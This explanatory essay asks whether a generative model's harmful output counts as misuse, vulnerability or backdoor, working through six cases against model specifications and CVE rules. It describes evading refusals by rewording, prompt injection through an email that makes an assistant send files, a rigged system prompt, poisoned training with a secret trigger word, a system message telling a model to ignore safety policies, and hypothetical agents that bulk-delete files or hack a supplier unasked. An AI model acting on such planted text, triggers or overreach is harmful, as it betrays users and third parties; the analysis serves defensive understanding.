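# When a generative model carries out a harmful instruction: vulnerability, backdoor or misuse

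## Six example cases and the basic terms

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new text, images, sound or computer code from an instruction, called a prompt. The best-known kind are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies build these models to do what people ask, and people sometimes ask for harmful things, such as a fraudulent email or a faked photograph of a neighbour. Someone who sees only the harmful output cannot tell whether the model was attacked, was tampered with before its release, or worked as designed for a person with bad aims.

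The problem is less acute for most software. If a spreadsheet program sends a file's contents to a stranger, something is wrong, because nobody wants it to do that. But a language model has the very general function of carrying out instructions in ordinary language. Writing a phishing email (a message that tricks its reader into giving away a password or money) takes the same ability as writing a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice.

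OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public account of how its models should behave. The document treats harmful instructions as a separate category of risk from misaligned goals and mistakes in execution, because the model might cause harm "by simply following user or developer instructions". It tells models to obey unless a request falls into certain categories that call for a refusal or a safe partial answer. It places a model misled by text on a malicious website under misaligned goals, even though that model also did what a piece of text told it to do. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the changes described in its *Model Release Notes* concern other matters, such as conversations with teenagers.

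### How a model comes to follow instructions, and to refuse them

Developers make a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in trillions of tokens of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside computer science, describes this text as the web, or a very large part of it, plus program code, digitised books, scientific papers and encyclopaedias. A collection of that size presumably contains many fraudulent emails, as well as articles that warn against them, so the model learns to write such emails during pre-training.

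*Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate language models, uses the term "base model" for a model that has only been pre-trained. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer it. Given the line "Write a recipe for leek soup", it may continue with another cookery exercise instead of a recipe.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but it now trains on instructions paired with the responses the developer wants. Special markers, together called a chat template, show where the instruction begins and ends. Many developers add preference tuning, which trains the model to favour answers that people or other models rate more highly.

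Neither procedure separates harmful instructions from harmless ones unless the developer puts the difference into the examples. Assistants that follow instructions therefore risk complying with malicious requests too, as *Every Sample Counts* (2026) notes, and a common response is to train them to refuse. The paper writes the aim as a condition on the trained model:

π(y | x) ≥ ε

Here x is an unsafe prompt, y is a refusal, π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y, and ε is a minimum that the developer sets. The condition should hold for nearly every prompt drawn from a given distribution of unsafe prompts. It only sets a minimum probability of refusal, and it doesn't cover requests worded unlike anything in that distribution. Training of this sort can also make the model refuse safe questions, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

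How well refusal works depends on the model and the training method. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching refusal to three open models of eight or nine billion parameters: ordinary worked examples, examples with written-out reasoning that justifies the decision, and preference tuning. The method changed how refusal came about inside the model, and the researchers caution against treating any current method as a reliable defence. In tests reported in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an older open model tuned to follow instructions, complied with about 70 per cent of a set of harmful requests. Refusal training can also be undone. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a hundred malicious examples and roughly an hour of computing on one graphics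 processor were enough to subvert models with safety training. Models evidently keep the ability to write the phishing email after refusal training, which mainly changes how readily they write it.

Image generators are a second kind of generative model. The common type, a diffusion model, learns from captioned pictures to turn random noise, step by step, into an image that fits a written description. Because it produces pictures rather than conversation, refusals usually come from a filter that checks the prompt beforehand or the picture afterwards. Such a filter and a trained refusal are both safeguards, measures meant to stop harmful use. Harmful images raise the same puzzle as harmful text, except in where the harm lies. A phishing email does harm when it is sent and believed, whereas Zhang and colleagues observe that a fabricated intimate picture of a real person is itself the harm. They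 also cite BadDiffusion, an experiment that planted a hidden behaviour in a diffusion model during training without making its ordinary pictures worse.

### Whose words reach the model

People often use a model through a product built by an operator, which is a business or individual other than the company that trained the model. An airline that offers a customer-service chat is one example. Operators mostly give their instructions in a system prompt, a text that the application places before the conversation and that users often cannot see.

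*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, recognises three kinds of principal, meaning a party whose instructions the model should act on: Anthropic, operators and users. Emails, documents and search results are not principals, whoever wrote them. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them but should not simply carry them out.

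OpenAI uses a similar scheme but different terms. It calls its operators "developers" and reserves "system message" for text that it adds itself. Each message has a role that determines its authority. OpenAI's messages outrank the operator's, which outrank the user's. Web pages, quoted passages and the results of software tools have no authority unless a principal grants them some. A few rules outrank all messages, and no operator or user can change them. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, such a rule blocks a request for help with a bomb, whereas a user can override the default policy against abuse by asking for a round of comic insults.

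The application, however, delivers all of this as one text. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) gives the arrangement for custom GPTs, the tailored chatbots that people can build inside ChatGPT. If p is the builder's system prompt, q the user's query and f the model, the reply is

r = f(p ⊕ q)

where ⊕ means that the application joins the two texts end to end. An email that an assistant opens on the user's behalf joins the same sequence. The chat template marks the joins, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has to learn from examples what they signify. Even the roles are less tidy than they look, since OpenAI uses the user role both for what users write and as a catch-all for other data.

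*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the model's architecture. Every token passes through the same attention mechanism, which calculates how each part of the text influences the others, and nothing in that mechanism distinguishes an instruction from material to read. Training can teach a model to make this distinction much of the time, although it still sometimes fails. The IBM researchers trained two small models on text in which reserved markers identify the one instruction to execute. On two published sets of attacks, conventionally tuned versions of the models obeyed planted instructions in 53 to 100 per cent of attempts, while the new versions did so in at most 5.6 per cent.

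An output is faithful to a party if it does what that party instructed. Because several parties write into one text, calling an output faithful or obedient means little without naming the party. The same reply can be faithful to the operator and work against the user.

### The six cases

The cases below are simplified so that each differs from its neighbours in a few respects only.

1. *The plain request.* A user asks a chatbot for a phishing email and gets it. The user gives the instruction and knows what the email is for; the people harmed are its later recipients, who take no part in the conversation and know nothing of it.

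2. *The evaded refusal.* The same user asks for the email and the chatbot refuses. The user rewords the request, perhaps as a sample for a staff training course, and the chatbot writes the email. The victims are again its recipients, but the user now knows that the chatbot's makers wanted to withhold it.

3. *The planted instruction.* A user asks an AI assistant to go through the inbox, where a message from a stranger tells the assistant to send the stranger certain files. The assistant sends them. The stranger gives the harmful instruction, and the user, who suffers the loss, is unaware of it at the time.

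4. *The rigged chatbot.* The builder of a custom chatbot that sorts reviews into positive and negative writes in its system prompt that any review containing a certain word is negative. Only the builder knows of the rule. Users who rely on the labels get false ones, and the businesses under review may lose custom.

5. *The secret word.* Somebody poisons a model's training data, which means tampering with it so that the finished model behaves as the tamperer wishes. The model now carries out any harmful request that contains a word known only to the poisoner, who can type it whenever it is useful. The developer and all other users see a model that refuses normally, and the harm falls on whomever the poisoner chooses as a target.

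6. *The documented switch.* A vendor openly offers approved customers, such as firms that test other companies' security, a setting that removes the model's refusals. The customer turns it on and gives the instructions, with the vendor's knowledge and consent. Nobody need come to harm, though outsiders will if a customer turns the outputs against them.

These cases are all plausible. Zhang and colleagues describe how cheaply language models can now write phishing emails tailored to a particular recipient. They also cite work in which researchers poisoned the human feedback used in training, creating a universal way past a model's refusals, much like the secret word. Something similar to the documented switch is already available commercially. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company's Daybreak programme has offered approved security defenders two special tiers of access since August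 2026.

Four of the cases (the plain request, the evaded refusal, the secret word and the documented switch) can produce exactly the same phishing email, so the output alone is not enough to tell them apart.

### Four labels and five criteria

Misuse is harmful use of a working function by someone entitled to use the system. A security policy is the set of rules, written or understood, on who may see, change or do what. An attack is a deliberate act that makes a system behave against its security policy or against the interests of those it serves. A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to violate a security policy. Our working definition of a backdoor is a deliberately planted, undisclosed behaviour that gives power over the system to those who know how to activate it.

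The field uses "vulnerability" more loosely. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) counts a weakness as a vulnerability even if people can only trigger it by accident, and includes safety and fairness among the objectives of security, alongside the traditional confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under a definition this broad, almost any harmful output could be a sign of a vulnerability, so the word would no longer distinguish one kind of case from another.

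There are five candidate criteria for assigning the labels, and each calls for different evidence:

- *Departure from a specification.* The specification is the stated or implied account of what the model should and should not do in a given context, so one needs to know what that account is and whose it is.
- *Violation of a security policy.* This turns on who had permission to do what.
- *The source of the instruction.* One has to trace the text back to its author and ask whether the author is a principal.
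- *An intended trigger.* A trigger is the input condition that switches a behaviour on, and one would need to show that somebody put it there on purpose.
- *Hidden behaviour.* Here the evidence concerns what each party knew, and a behaviour can be hidden from users while the operator knows all about it.

### What hangs on the label

How a case is labelled helps determine who has to act on it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang match kinds of attacker with suitable defences, and different parties control those defences. For a person who types harmful prompts, they list refusal training, output filters, rate limits and abuse monitoring, which the developer and operator can share. For an outsider who plants text in emails or web pages, the defences include keeping outside text separate from instructions and giving the assistant only the access it needs, which is largely up to whoever builds the assistant.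 Poisoned training data calls for records of where the data came from and scans for tampering, which only those who hold the data can provide. If the operator is the suspect, the defences are audit logs, approval procedures and a division of duties. Contracts can also assign responsibility, as when Anthropic requires operators to accept its usage policies and, with them, responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms.

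The remedy differs too. A patch can fix a fault in the software around the model, while a behaviour in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, may require retraining the model. Account bans and prosecutions are aimed at people. A ban also requires an account, and Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone can run a downloaded open-weight model with no cloud account and no log on a provider's servers. The wrong remedy can leave the danger in place. If a company mistakes the use of the secret word for ordinary misuse and closes the account of the person who typed it, the word will still work for the next person who learns it.

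Zhang and colleagues distinguish security failures, which more often lead to technical countermeasures, from safety harms, where the response depends more on platform policy, cooperation between institutions and legislation. Delays in governance therefore matter more for safety harms. Their examples include fabricated intimate images, which the United States has addressed in the Take It Down Act.

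Finally, the label affects the person who found the problem and the public. Many companies pay outsiders for reports of security flaws, within limits each company sets. A public registry also assigns numbers to recognised vulnerabilities so that customers can look them up. EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking anything, is listed there as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Someone who reports that a chatbot wrote a phishing email on request may instead be referred to the abuse team, receive no payment and see no public notice.

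## Specification: whether a departure from intended behaviour decides the matter

Engineers usually call a product defective when it does something its specification rules out. For generative models, the strongest form of this idea is that an output is a defect if and only if the specification forbids it. Every forbidden output is then a defect, even if it hurts nobody. No permitted output is a defect, however much harm it causes, and the blame for that harm lies with the user or with whoever wrote the specification. On this view, a chatbot that writes a phishing email on request has malfunctioned if its specification forbids such emails, but if its specification allows them, the chatbot worked correctly and the user misused it.

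One purpose of the Model Spec, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), is to help people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". The blogger thezvi similarly argues in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that a written specification, even a bad one, is useful because readers can learn whether the company intended a response and whether the company met its own standard.

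*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) builds a reporting procedure on the same idea. In software security, the finder of a weakness customarily tells the vendor privately and allows time for a repair before going public. The paper proposes a counterpart for biased or otherwise unwanted behaviour that falls outside the usual definition of a vulnerability. It defines a flaw as "unexpected model behavior that is outside of the defined intent and scope" of the model's design. Intent covers the model's stated purpose, intended uses and expected performance. Scope is the range of inputs, outputs and uses that count as valid, together with known limitations. The vendor writes both into an extended model card, a document accompanying the model. Anyone who reports a flaw submits sample inputs and outputs and argues that they contradict the card.

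Under this definition, the same picture can be a flaw in one image generator and an ordinary result in another. Under one sample mission statement in the proposal, pictures must be safe for work and for children, so a gory picture would contradict it. The mission statement for a generator sold to makers of horror films would not include that requirement.

The proposal is also more cautious than "if and only if" suggests, because machine-learning systems are expected to make mistakes. Cattell and colleagues point out that one email missed by a spam filter does not show a flaw worth reporting, whereas the vendor would benefit from knowing about an easily repeated way to get past the filter. They allow that some outputs are unacceptable even once, but they usually look for a pattern, and a single phishing email might not establish one.

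### Doing what was asked and doing what is allowed

Whether an output does what somebody asked is one matter, and whether the specification permits it is another. A little notation keeps them apart. Let c be the context, meaning the product in which the model runs and all the text that reaches the model. Let Sat_p(c) be the set of outputs that satisfy party p's instruction in that context, and S(c) the set of outputs that the specification permits. An output y is faithful to p if

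y ∈ Sat_p(c)

and departs from the specification if

y ∉ S(c)

An output can be in both sets, only one, or neither. The Model Spec contains an example of each combination, with the user as party p.

| | Permitted: y ∈ S(c) | Forbidden: y ∉ S(c) |
|---|---|---|
| **Does what the user asked:** y ∈ Sat_user(c) | A business plan for a tobacco company | The quantity of explosive for a bomb that the user intends to build |
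| **Does not do what the user asked:** y ∉ Sat_user(c) | A hint from a maths tutor, for a student who demanded the full solution | Deletion of all the files of a user who asked for a tidier desktop |

A model that does a bomb calculation on request is obedient but still defective, so following an instruction doesn't show that a model is working as intended. Conversely, a tutoring model that gives only a hint annoys the student who wanted the answer, but it works as intended because the tutoring company told it to withhold the answer. A person or model that deletes a user's files by mistake neither follows the user's instructions nor behaves as intended.

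That last example depends on how one reads the instruction, because emptying a desktop does, in a sense, clean it. OpenAI (2025) tells its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. Sat_p(c) is likewise best understood as the outputs that do what p evidently meant.

It also matters whose satisfaction the subscript refers to. The hint is in Sat_operator(c) but not in Sat_user(c). In the planted-instruction case, the assistant's sending the files satisfies only the stranger who wrote the email.

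*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar sets in a benchmark for planted instructions. It splits the input into a trusted part t, which holds the user's request and the system's instructions, and an untrusted part u, such as retrieved documents. For each task τ it defines a set V_τ of acceptable outcomes and a set D_τ of incorrect or harmful ones. In the paper's running example, a user wants a public announcement of a workshop, based on planning notes that give the time as 10 a.m. An attacker adds a line to the notes asking for 11 a.m. instead. The resulting announcement looks fine and does what the attacker asked, but it belongs to D_τ. The original task and a policy chosen in advance fix both sets, so an attacker cannot make an outcome acceptable by requesting it in u.

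V_τ, however, combines the two relations. It contains only outcomes that both fulfil the user's request and respect the applicable rules, so it corresponds roughly to Sat_user(c) ∩ S(c). That suits a benchmark in which every user's request is legitimate. It would be less helpful for the plain request if the specification forbids phishing emails, because then no output could satisfy both the user and the specification. The intersection would be empty, so V_τ would exclude both a proper refusal and the email.

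### What the present specifications contain

The permitted outputs, S(c), depend on which instructions apply in the conversation, and OpenAI describes a procedure for working those out. The model first collects every candidate instruction from the Model Spec and from the unquoted text of messages. Root rules have the most authority, followed by instructions from OpenAI, the operator and the user, and then guidelines. The model then discards any candidate that conflicts with the wording or purpose of a higher one, has been replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake. It should follow the rest.

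A user can override a guideline implicitly. For example, asking for the speech of a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Neither operators nor users can override a root rule. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator tells a library assistant that it may output any book at full length, and a user asks for the full text of a children's story. Although the full text would satisfy both of them, the model should decline because respect for copyright is a root rule.

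The October 2025 text says that when a user or operator seeks help with illicit behaviour, "the assistant should refuse to help". The assistant should refuse a user who reveals such an intention "even if it would have provided the same information in a different context". OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The assistant should give the answer, 4π/3 or about 4.2 cubic metres, since mentioning a bomb is no reason to refuse. It should withhold the same figure from a user who wants it in order to buy enough explosives.

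The model can infer a user's intent only from what the user reveals. OpenAI tells it to assume good intentions in unclear cases and not to question users about their aims to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI accepts that a thief could learn common shoplifting methods by posing as a shopkeeper. It classes this as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior", to be handled under its usage policies, if necessary by action against the account. By OpenAI's standard, a model that answers the thief has therefore not departed from its specification.

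Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves more to judgement. It has a short list of things that Claude must never help with. For most other requests, Claude is meant to weigh the likely benefits against the likely harms, taking into account what other people who send the same message probably want. Operators can widen or narrow many of the defaults within limits that Anthropic sets. Judgement can handle situations that no rule covers, but it also makes departures harder to establish, because two careful readers may weigh the same request differently, which leaves the boundary of S(c) unclear.

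Applied to the six cases, with a specification like OpenAI's, the criterion gives these verdicts:

| Case | Whose instruction the output satisfies | Does the developer's specification permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| The plain request | The user's | No, if the request reveals the fraud |
| The evaded refusal | The user's | Possibly, if the new wording looks innocent |
| The planted instruction | The stranger's | No |
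| The rigged chatbot | The builder's | Debatable: builders have wide latitude, but the labels mislead users |
| The secret word | The poisoner's | No |
| The documented switch | The customer's | Yes, in the product that includes the switch |

Under the specification, the plain request, the planted instruction and the secret word all count as defects. But they are caused by a user with bad aims, an outsider's email and tampered training data respectively, and each needs a different remedy. Even if every verdict in the table is right, the specification shows only that something went wrong in these three cases and doesn't help tell them apart.

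### Requests that the authors did not foresee

The criterion assumes that the specification covers every output, but real specifications do not. OpenAI acknowledges that its usage policies prohibit some harmful uses that the Model Spec does not specifically address, and it names spam and scams as examples of prohibited uses. Such harms depend on what people do with a text after the model has written it. Suppose the user in the plain request never mentions theft and asks for an email in which a bank asks its customers to confirm their details. Banks do send such emails, so the rule on illicit behaviour may not apply, and the usage policies govern the customer's conduct rather than the model's output.

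Outsiders also cannot read the whole of S(c). OpenAI describes the public document as consistent with its intentions, but not as a record of every distinction in its internal policy. A reporter who finds no rule in it against an output therefore cannot be sure that the company has none.

Taken literally, the "only if" half of the criterion would clear every output that the specification's writers forgot to forbid. It is fairer to divide outputs into permitted, forbidden and unaddressed. The sets in Gong and colleagues' benchmark allow for unaddressed outputs, because D_τ need not contain everything outside V_τ.

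Supporters of the criterion can answer that a specification includes what it implies. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which needs something like case law to settle unanticipated situations, and the document's statement of aims helps interpret ambiguous passages. Where the aims give no guidance, supporters can appeal to what users may reasonably expect. Users expect an assistant not to send private files to a stranger, even without a written rule, just as they would expect this of a spreadsheet program. By that standard, carrying out the planted instruction would be a defect in practically any product.

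They are much less useful for the plain request. The user asked for the email and expects to get it. The people who will receive it would prefer that no chatbot wrote such things, but they are not users and have no agreement with the company. A refusal would also irritate some security trainers. Perhaps the public's expectations should count as well, but that is a claim about how companies ought to write their specifications, not about what a given specification implies.

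### The vendor as author

A company that writes the specification can also rewrite it. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI calls this a serious bug and says it will change either the behaviour or the document until they match. Changing the document is often innocent. In October 2025, according to its release notes, OpenAI clarified that models may sometimes treat a tool's output as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. A programming assistant that follows instructions in a project's README file is doing what most programmers want, but a strict reading of the rule on untrusted text would have counted this as a departure from the specification.

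The same freedom would let a company escape an embarrassing report by declaring the behaviour intended. In Cattell and colleagues' scheme, the scope section is mainly for excluding known problems that the vendor does not intend to fix, or cannot fix, within a year. One of their sample entries describes a language model with no protections and puts prompt injection out of scope. A vendor that excluded enough problems would have a product with no flaws by this criterion. If a company openly permitted its chatbot to write scams, the chatbot would not count as flawed either, and the obvious complaint would be about the company's choice of rules.

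One partial safeguard is to judge an output against the specification that applied when the model produced it, so that a vendor cannot excuse a fault by editing the specification later. OpenAI keeps a public changelog and tells each model to follow the version it was trained on. Cattell and colleagues propose an outside check on new exclusions. Under their proposal, a vendor may reject a report because the behaviour is intended, it is out of scope, or the samples are statistically unsound. The reporter can then appeal to an independent panel, which may ask the vendor for supporting data and examine confidential material that the reporter cannot see.

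If the panel had to accept the card as written, it could do little about one that excludes everything. The researchers therefore add a "common use" clause for general-purpose models. It brings a use into scope once the share of users or number of deployments passes a threshold, even if the vendor never intended that use. The proposal gives no figures for the threshold. Before deciding a case, the panel also assesses how severe and widespread the harm is, and it may recommend public disclosure of a problem that remains out of scope.

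This makes the scheme fairer, but it also means that the specification alone no longer decides the matter. A panel that weighs severity and prevalence is also judging which harms matter, because the vendor's own account could not be trusted to settle the question.

### Models with little or no specification

Some models come with almost no description of what they should refuse. Cattell and colleagues contrast Llama 2, which Meta released with an extensive model card, with an early model from the French company Mistral, whose card was too sparse to support their procedure. Mistral intended its model as a base for others to adapt and build into larger systems. Cattell and colleagues observe that stating such an intent rules out many of the flaws that people might otherwise report.

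After an open model is released, anyone with the weights can train away its refusals, and it is then unclear whose specification applies. The original developer wanted the model to refuse harmful requests, but the person who removed the refusals did not. If that person publishes the altered model as free of refusals and a user asks it for a phishing email and gets one, the model has done what its latest maker intended, so it would be odd to call the email a defect. The plain request is then misuse of a working product, although one can still object to the decision to publish the altered model.

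A model that never refuses requests can still have a specification. People who download it expect it to answer them and to do so on their behalf. If it also inserted a security hole into any program that mentioned a particular company, users would recognise that it was not doing what its maker had led them to expect, even if its model card did not prohibit this.

The system around a model can also have a specification that the model lacks. In an example from Cattell and colleagues, a language model can produce hate speech, according to its card, but the complete product includes a second model that detects and blocks it, according to the product's card. Hate speech that reaches a user is then a flaw in the product, even though the language model behaved as documented. This is often a sensible way to treat open-weight models, because a business that builds a public service on one has made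 promises to its customers, whether or not the supplier of the weights made any.

### When training does not match the text

A specification describes intended behaviour, and training only approximates it. OpenAI gives several reasons for the mismatch. Training can lag behind changes to the specification, which is usually written up to three months ahead of current behaviour. It can accidentally teach something the specification forbids, and it cannot cover every situation that arises. A model may also give the right outputs during training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new circumstances.

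On its own test scenarios, OpenAI reports overall compliance with the Model Spec of 72 per cent for GPT-4o, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The tests cover tone and personality as well as safety, so the remaining 13 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking is not the rate at which it complies with harmful requests. The results do suggest that departures of some kind from intended behaviour are common in models that nobody has tampered with.

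The text has to remain the standard even when no model fully meets it, just as a speed limit still applies on a road where many people exceed it. If S(c) were instead whatever the model tends to output, no tendency could ever be a defect, and the planted behaviour that the secret word triggers would become part of the specification as soon as the poisoned training had finished.

But keeping the Model Spec as the standard doesn't show why a model departed from it. The reasons OpenAI gives are all accidental, whereas poisoning is a deliberate way to train a model to do what the Model Spec forbids. A single forbidden email in the logs could result from a gap in the refusal training or from a poisoner's secret word, and it violates the Model Spec either way. To find the cause, the developer would have to test which inputs trigger the behaviour and examine where the training data came from.

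### One model under two sets of rules

The documented switch shows most clearly that a specification belongs to a product as well as to a model. In one of OpenAI's examples, a system message announces a special "safety testing mode" and tells the model to ignore all safety policies, and a user then asks for a sexual story about a schoolchild. The model should refuse, because system messages cannot override root rules. Before September 2025 this was less clear, because the top tier of rules, then called "platform" (as in thezvi's summary, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*), had the same authority as system messages, as OpenAI notes. Under the current ranking, a switch that used a system message to override a root rule would itself be a defect.

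OpenAI nevertheless says that "rail free" models, which can output restricted content, are useful for safety testing. It objects only to publicly deployed models that drop their restrictions in response to a message. A vendor with rules like these can still offer approved customers a model without the usual refusals, but only under a separate arrangement with its own terms.

Anthropic has done something comparable on a commercial scale. In September 2026 it released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Write S_F(c) for the outputs permitted in Fable and S_M(c) for those permitted in Mythos. Where the rules differ, there can be an output y for which

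y ∈ S_M(c) and y ∉ S_F(c)

or the other way round. The model underneath is the same and so is the text of the output, but one product is working as intended and the other has a fault. Strictly speaking, a safeguard is a mechanism and a specification is a rule, so a difference in filters does not prove a difference in rules. It is good evidence, though, of what the vendor wants to withhold from each group of customers.

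For the documented switch, the criterion gives a clear and fairly convincing answer. An approved customer who turns off the refusals and gets a phishing email for a security exercise has received what the vendor agreed to supply. If the same customer uses the email to steal from people, the output is still within the specification, and the wrong is in how the customer used it. If someone without approval finds a way to turn the switch on, the fault is in access control, and the rules on authorization apply.

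### Harm that nobody asked for

A departure from the specification does not prove that somebody attacked the model. Suppose an assistant deletes the files of a user who wanted a tidier desktop. No outsider has planted an instruction, and the user meant no harm. In the notation above, the output lies outside S(c) and outside Sat_p(c) for every party p. OpenAI gives a milder case, in which a user asks for help with an overflowing inbox and the assistant starts unsubscribing and deleting in bulk without showing the user what it will remove. The assistant should have checked first, since some of those steps are hard to undo.

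Unrequested harm could be far more serious. Suppose a company asks an assistant to test the security of the company's network. The assistant finds no way in, so it breaks into a software supplier and tampers with an update that the company is due to install. This is an attack on the supplier, but a search for a malicious instruction would find nothing, because nobody attacked the model or told it to target the supplier.

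Gong and colleagues account for this in their benchmark by first running each task without any planted text. They do not attribute a deviation to an attack if it also appeared in that run. Investigators of a real incident can sometimes do the same by removing the suspicious email from the inbox and repeating the task several times to see whether the assistant still sends the files. If it does, the email was probably not the cause, even if its author was malicious.

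A deliberate act can also succeed without departing from the product's specification. The builder of the rigged chatbot wrote the rule about the forbidden word, so every false label conforms to the builder's own specification. Users would call this sabotage, but because the system prompt permits it, they would have to appeal to the developer's rules for builders or to what the builder led them to expect.

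## Vulnerability: what the public registry counts

A vendor writes its own specification, but it is not the final authority on whether its product contains a vulnerability. People in computer security usually consult the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, the public registry that lists EchoLeak. Each entry has a number and a short record of the products affected. The number lets suppliers, customers and makers of scanning software be sure they are discussing the same flaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), the list grew by 48,171 entries in 2025, and an engineer at Cisco expects about 70,000 more in 2026.

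MITRE, an American non-profit, produced all the entries until 2016. It now shares the work with CVE Numbering Authorities (assigners, for short). There were 412 of them in October 2024 (CVE Program, 2024). Many are suppliers that assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products. Others are open-source projects, security researchers, national response teams and companies that run bug bounties.

The supplier usually has the first chance to assign a number. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), version 4.2.0, in force since 25 August, the supplier has 72 hours to respond if the flaw is already public. If it declines or doesn't respond, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, direct another assigner to number it. If the flaw is not yet public and the supplier finds no vulnerability, whoever reported it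 has to open a dispute. An AI company that acts as its own assigner can therefore delay an entry for a public flaw but cannot block it.

### The definition

The rules define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. They also describe it as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy".

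A weakness is a general type of mistake, such as failing to check a visitor's input. A vulnerability is an exploitable case of a weakness in a particular product, even if nobody has exploited it yet. Confidentiality is harmed when people read what they have no right to read, integrity when they alter data or a system without permission, and availability when the system stops working for those entitled to use it. A security policy is explicit if it is written down and implicit if everybody takes it for granted.

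The semicolon leaves it unclear whether a flaw must fit both descriptions or only one. Rule 4.1.2's examples of a security impact are greater access for an attacker, reduced availability of a target, "or another violation of security policy". The word "another" suggests that the first two are also policy violations, so a violation alone might be enough, even if no data leaked and nothing broke.

An older definition, which Cattell and colleagues quoted in 2024, had no policy clause and limited the harm to "the affected component or components". The current definition does not specify whose confidentiality, integrity or availability must be harmed, which matters when the harm falls on someone who never used the product.

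### The rules that bear on models

Seven of the detailed rules are especially relevant to generative models. Those with "must" are mandatory, those with "should" are recommendations, and those with "may" leave the decision to the assigner.

| Rule | Instruction to assigners | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.2 | Do not count a condition that has no security impact | Should |
| 4.1.6 | Do not count the ability to get past inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation, unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability | Should |
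| 4.1.7 | Do not count general-purpose code that is deliberately malicious | Must |
| 4.1.8 | Products that someone has modified to make them malicious can count | May |
| 4.2.3 | Do not decide solely on the type of technology, such as AI | Must |
| 4.2.14 | If a product is vulnerable because it uses another product's function, give each vulnerable product its own entry where a secure way of using the function exists, and give them all a single entry where none exists | Must |
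| 4.4.3 | Assign an entry if the matter is still unclear after a good-faith effort | Should |

Rule 4.1.6 makes most sense for antivirus software. Like a spam filter, a virus scanner is bound to miss something, and one miss does not prove a flaw. Rules 4.1.7 and 4.1.8 distinguish computer viruses from respected programs to which someone has secretly added a backdoor. A virus is harmful, but it is not a defect in a product that people otherwise trust. Users of a backdoored program need a warning because they trust it.

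### The plain request

A user who asks a chatbot for a phishing email and gets it has not read anyone's data, altered the chatbot or stopped it working for others. People who believe the email may lose the confidentiality of their passwords, but on systems unconnected to the chatbot. Whether that loss counts is a matter of interpretation. If it did, a word processor would also have a vulnerability, because people can write phishing emails with one. This is a good reason to count only harm to the product and to the data and systems it handles.

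The policy clause is harder to apply because the assigner must decide whether a content policy, a rule about what a model may produce, is also a security policy. The rules leave it to assigners to judge whether a security policy "or claim" has been violated.

Some content policies resemble security policies because they limit what a user can get from a system, and vendors enforce them with filters and tests. The resemblance is closest when permission depends on who the user is, as when an approved security firm may get a phishing email but the public may not. A vendor's promises could also matter. Under rule 4.1.4, a physical attack on a device normally does not count, but it can if the product has a security feature, policy or supported claim to defend against it. By analogy, a company that advertised a chatbot as unable to write scams might turn its content policy into a security claim.

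For an ordinary chatbot, though, the objections are stronger. Most content rules apply to everybody and protect third parties from what users might do with a text, whereas the examples in the CVE rules concern attackers, access and targets. At the 2024 workshop, the speakers on AI said that poor responses from a language model do not receive CVE numbers, although a model that violates an explicit or implicit security policy could warrant one. They added that providers are generally not specific about what their models will not generate, which makes an implicit policy hard to establish. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, did publish a vulnerability note on ways past several chatbots' content rules, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), but the note listed no CVE entry, and DeepSeek replied that the problem was not an "architectural-level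 vulnerability".

An assigner who accepts a content policy as a security policy still has to consider rule 4.1.6, under which imperfect detection is not normally a vulnerability. A refusal resembles imperfect detection because the model or a filter has to recognise a harmful request and sometimes fails. If the rule covers refusals, an evaded refusal would not normally be a vulnerability, but it might be if a specific bug disabled the safeguard, such as one that made a filter skip every message above a certain length. The comparison with detection is disputable, since a trained refusal involves both recognising a request and selecting a response.

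An assigner would very probably reject the case of the plain request, because there was no refusal to get past. Rule 4.4.3 could change that outcome only if the assigner were undecided. A vendor could also choose to call the behaviour a vulnerability, in which case other assigners should agree under rule 4.1.1.

### The planted instruction

The planted instruction fits every part of the definition, even without a content policy. The assistant's weakness is that text from a stranger can steer it. The stranger exploits that weakness by sending an email, and the user's files lose their confidentiality. Few people would dispute the implicit policy that strangers may not have those files.

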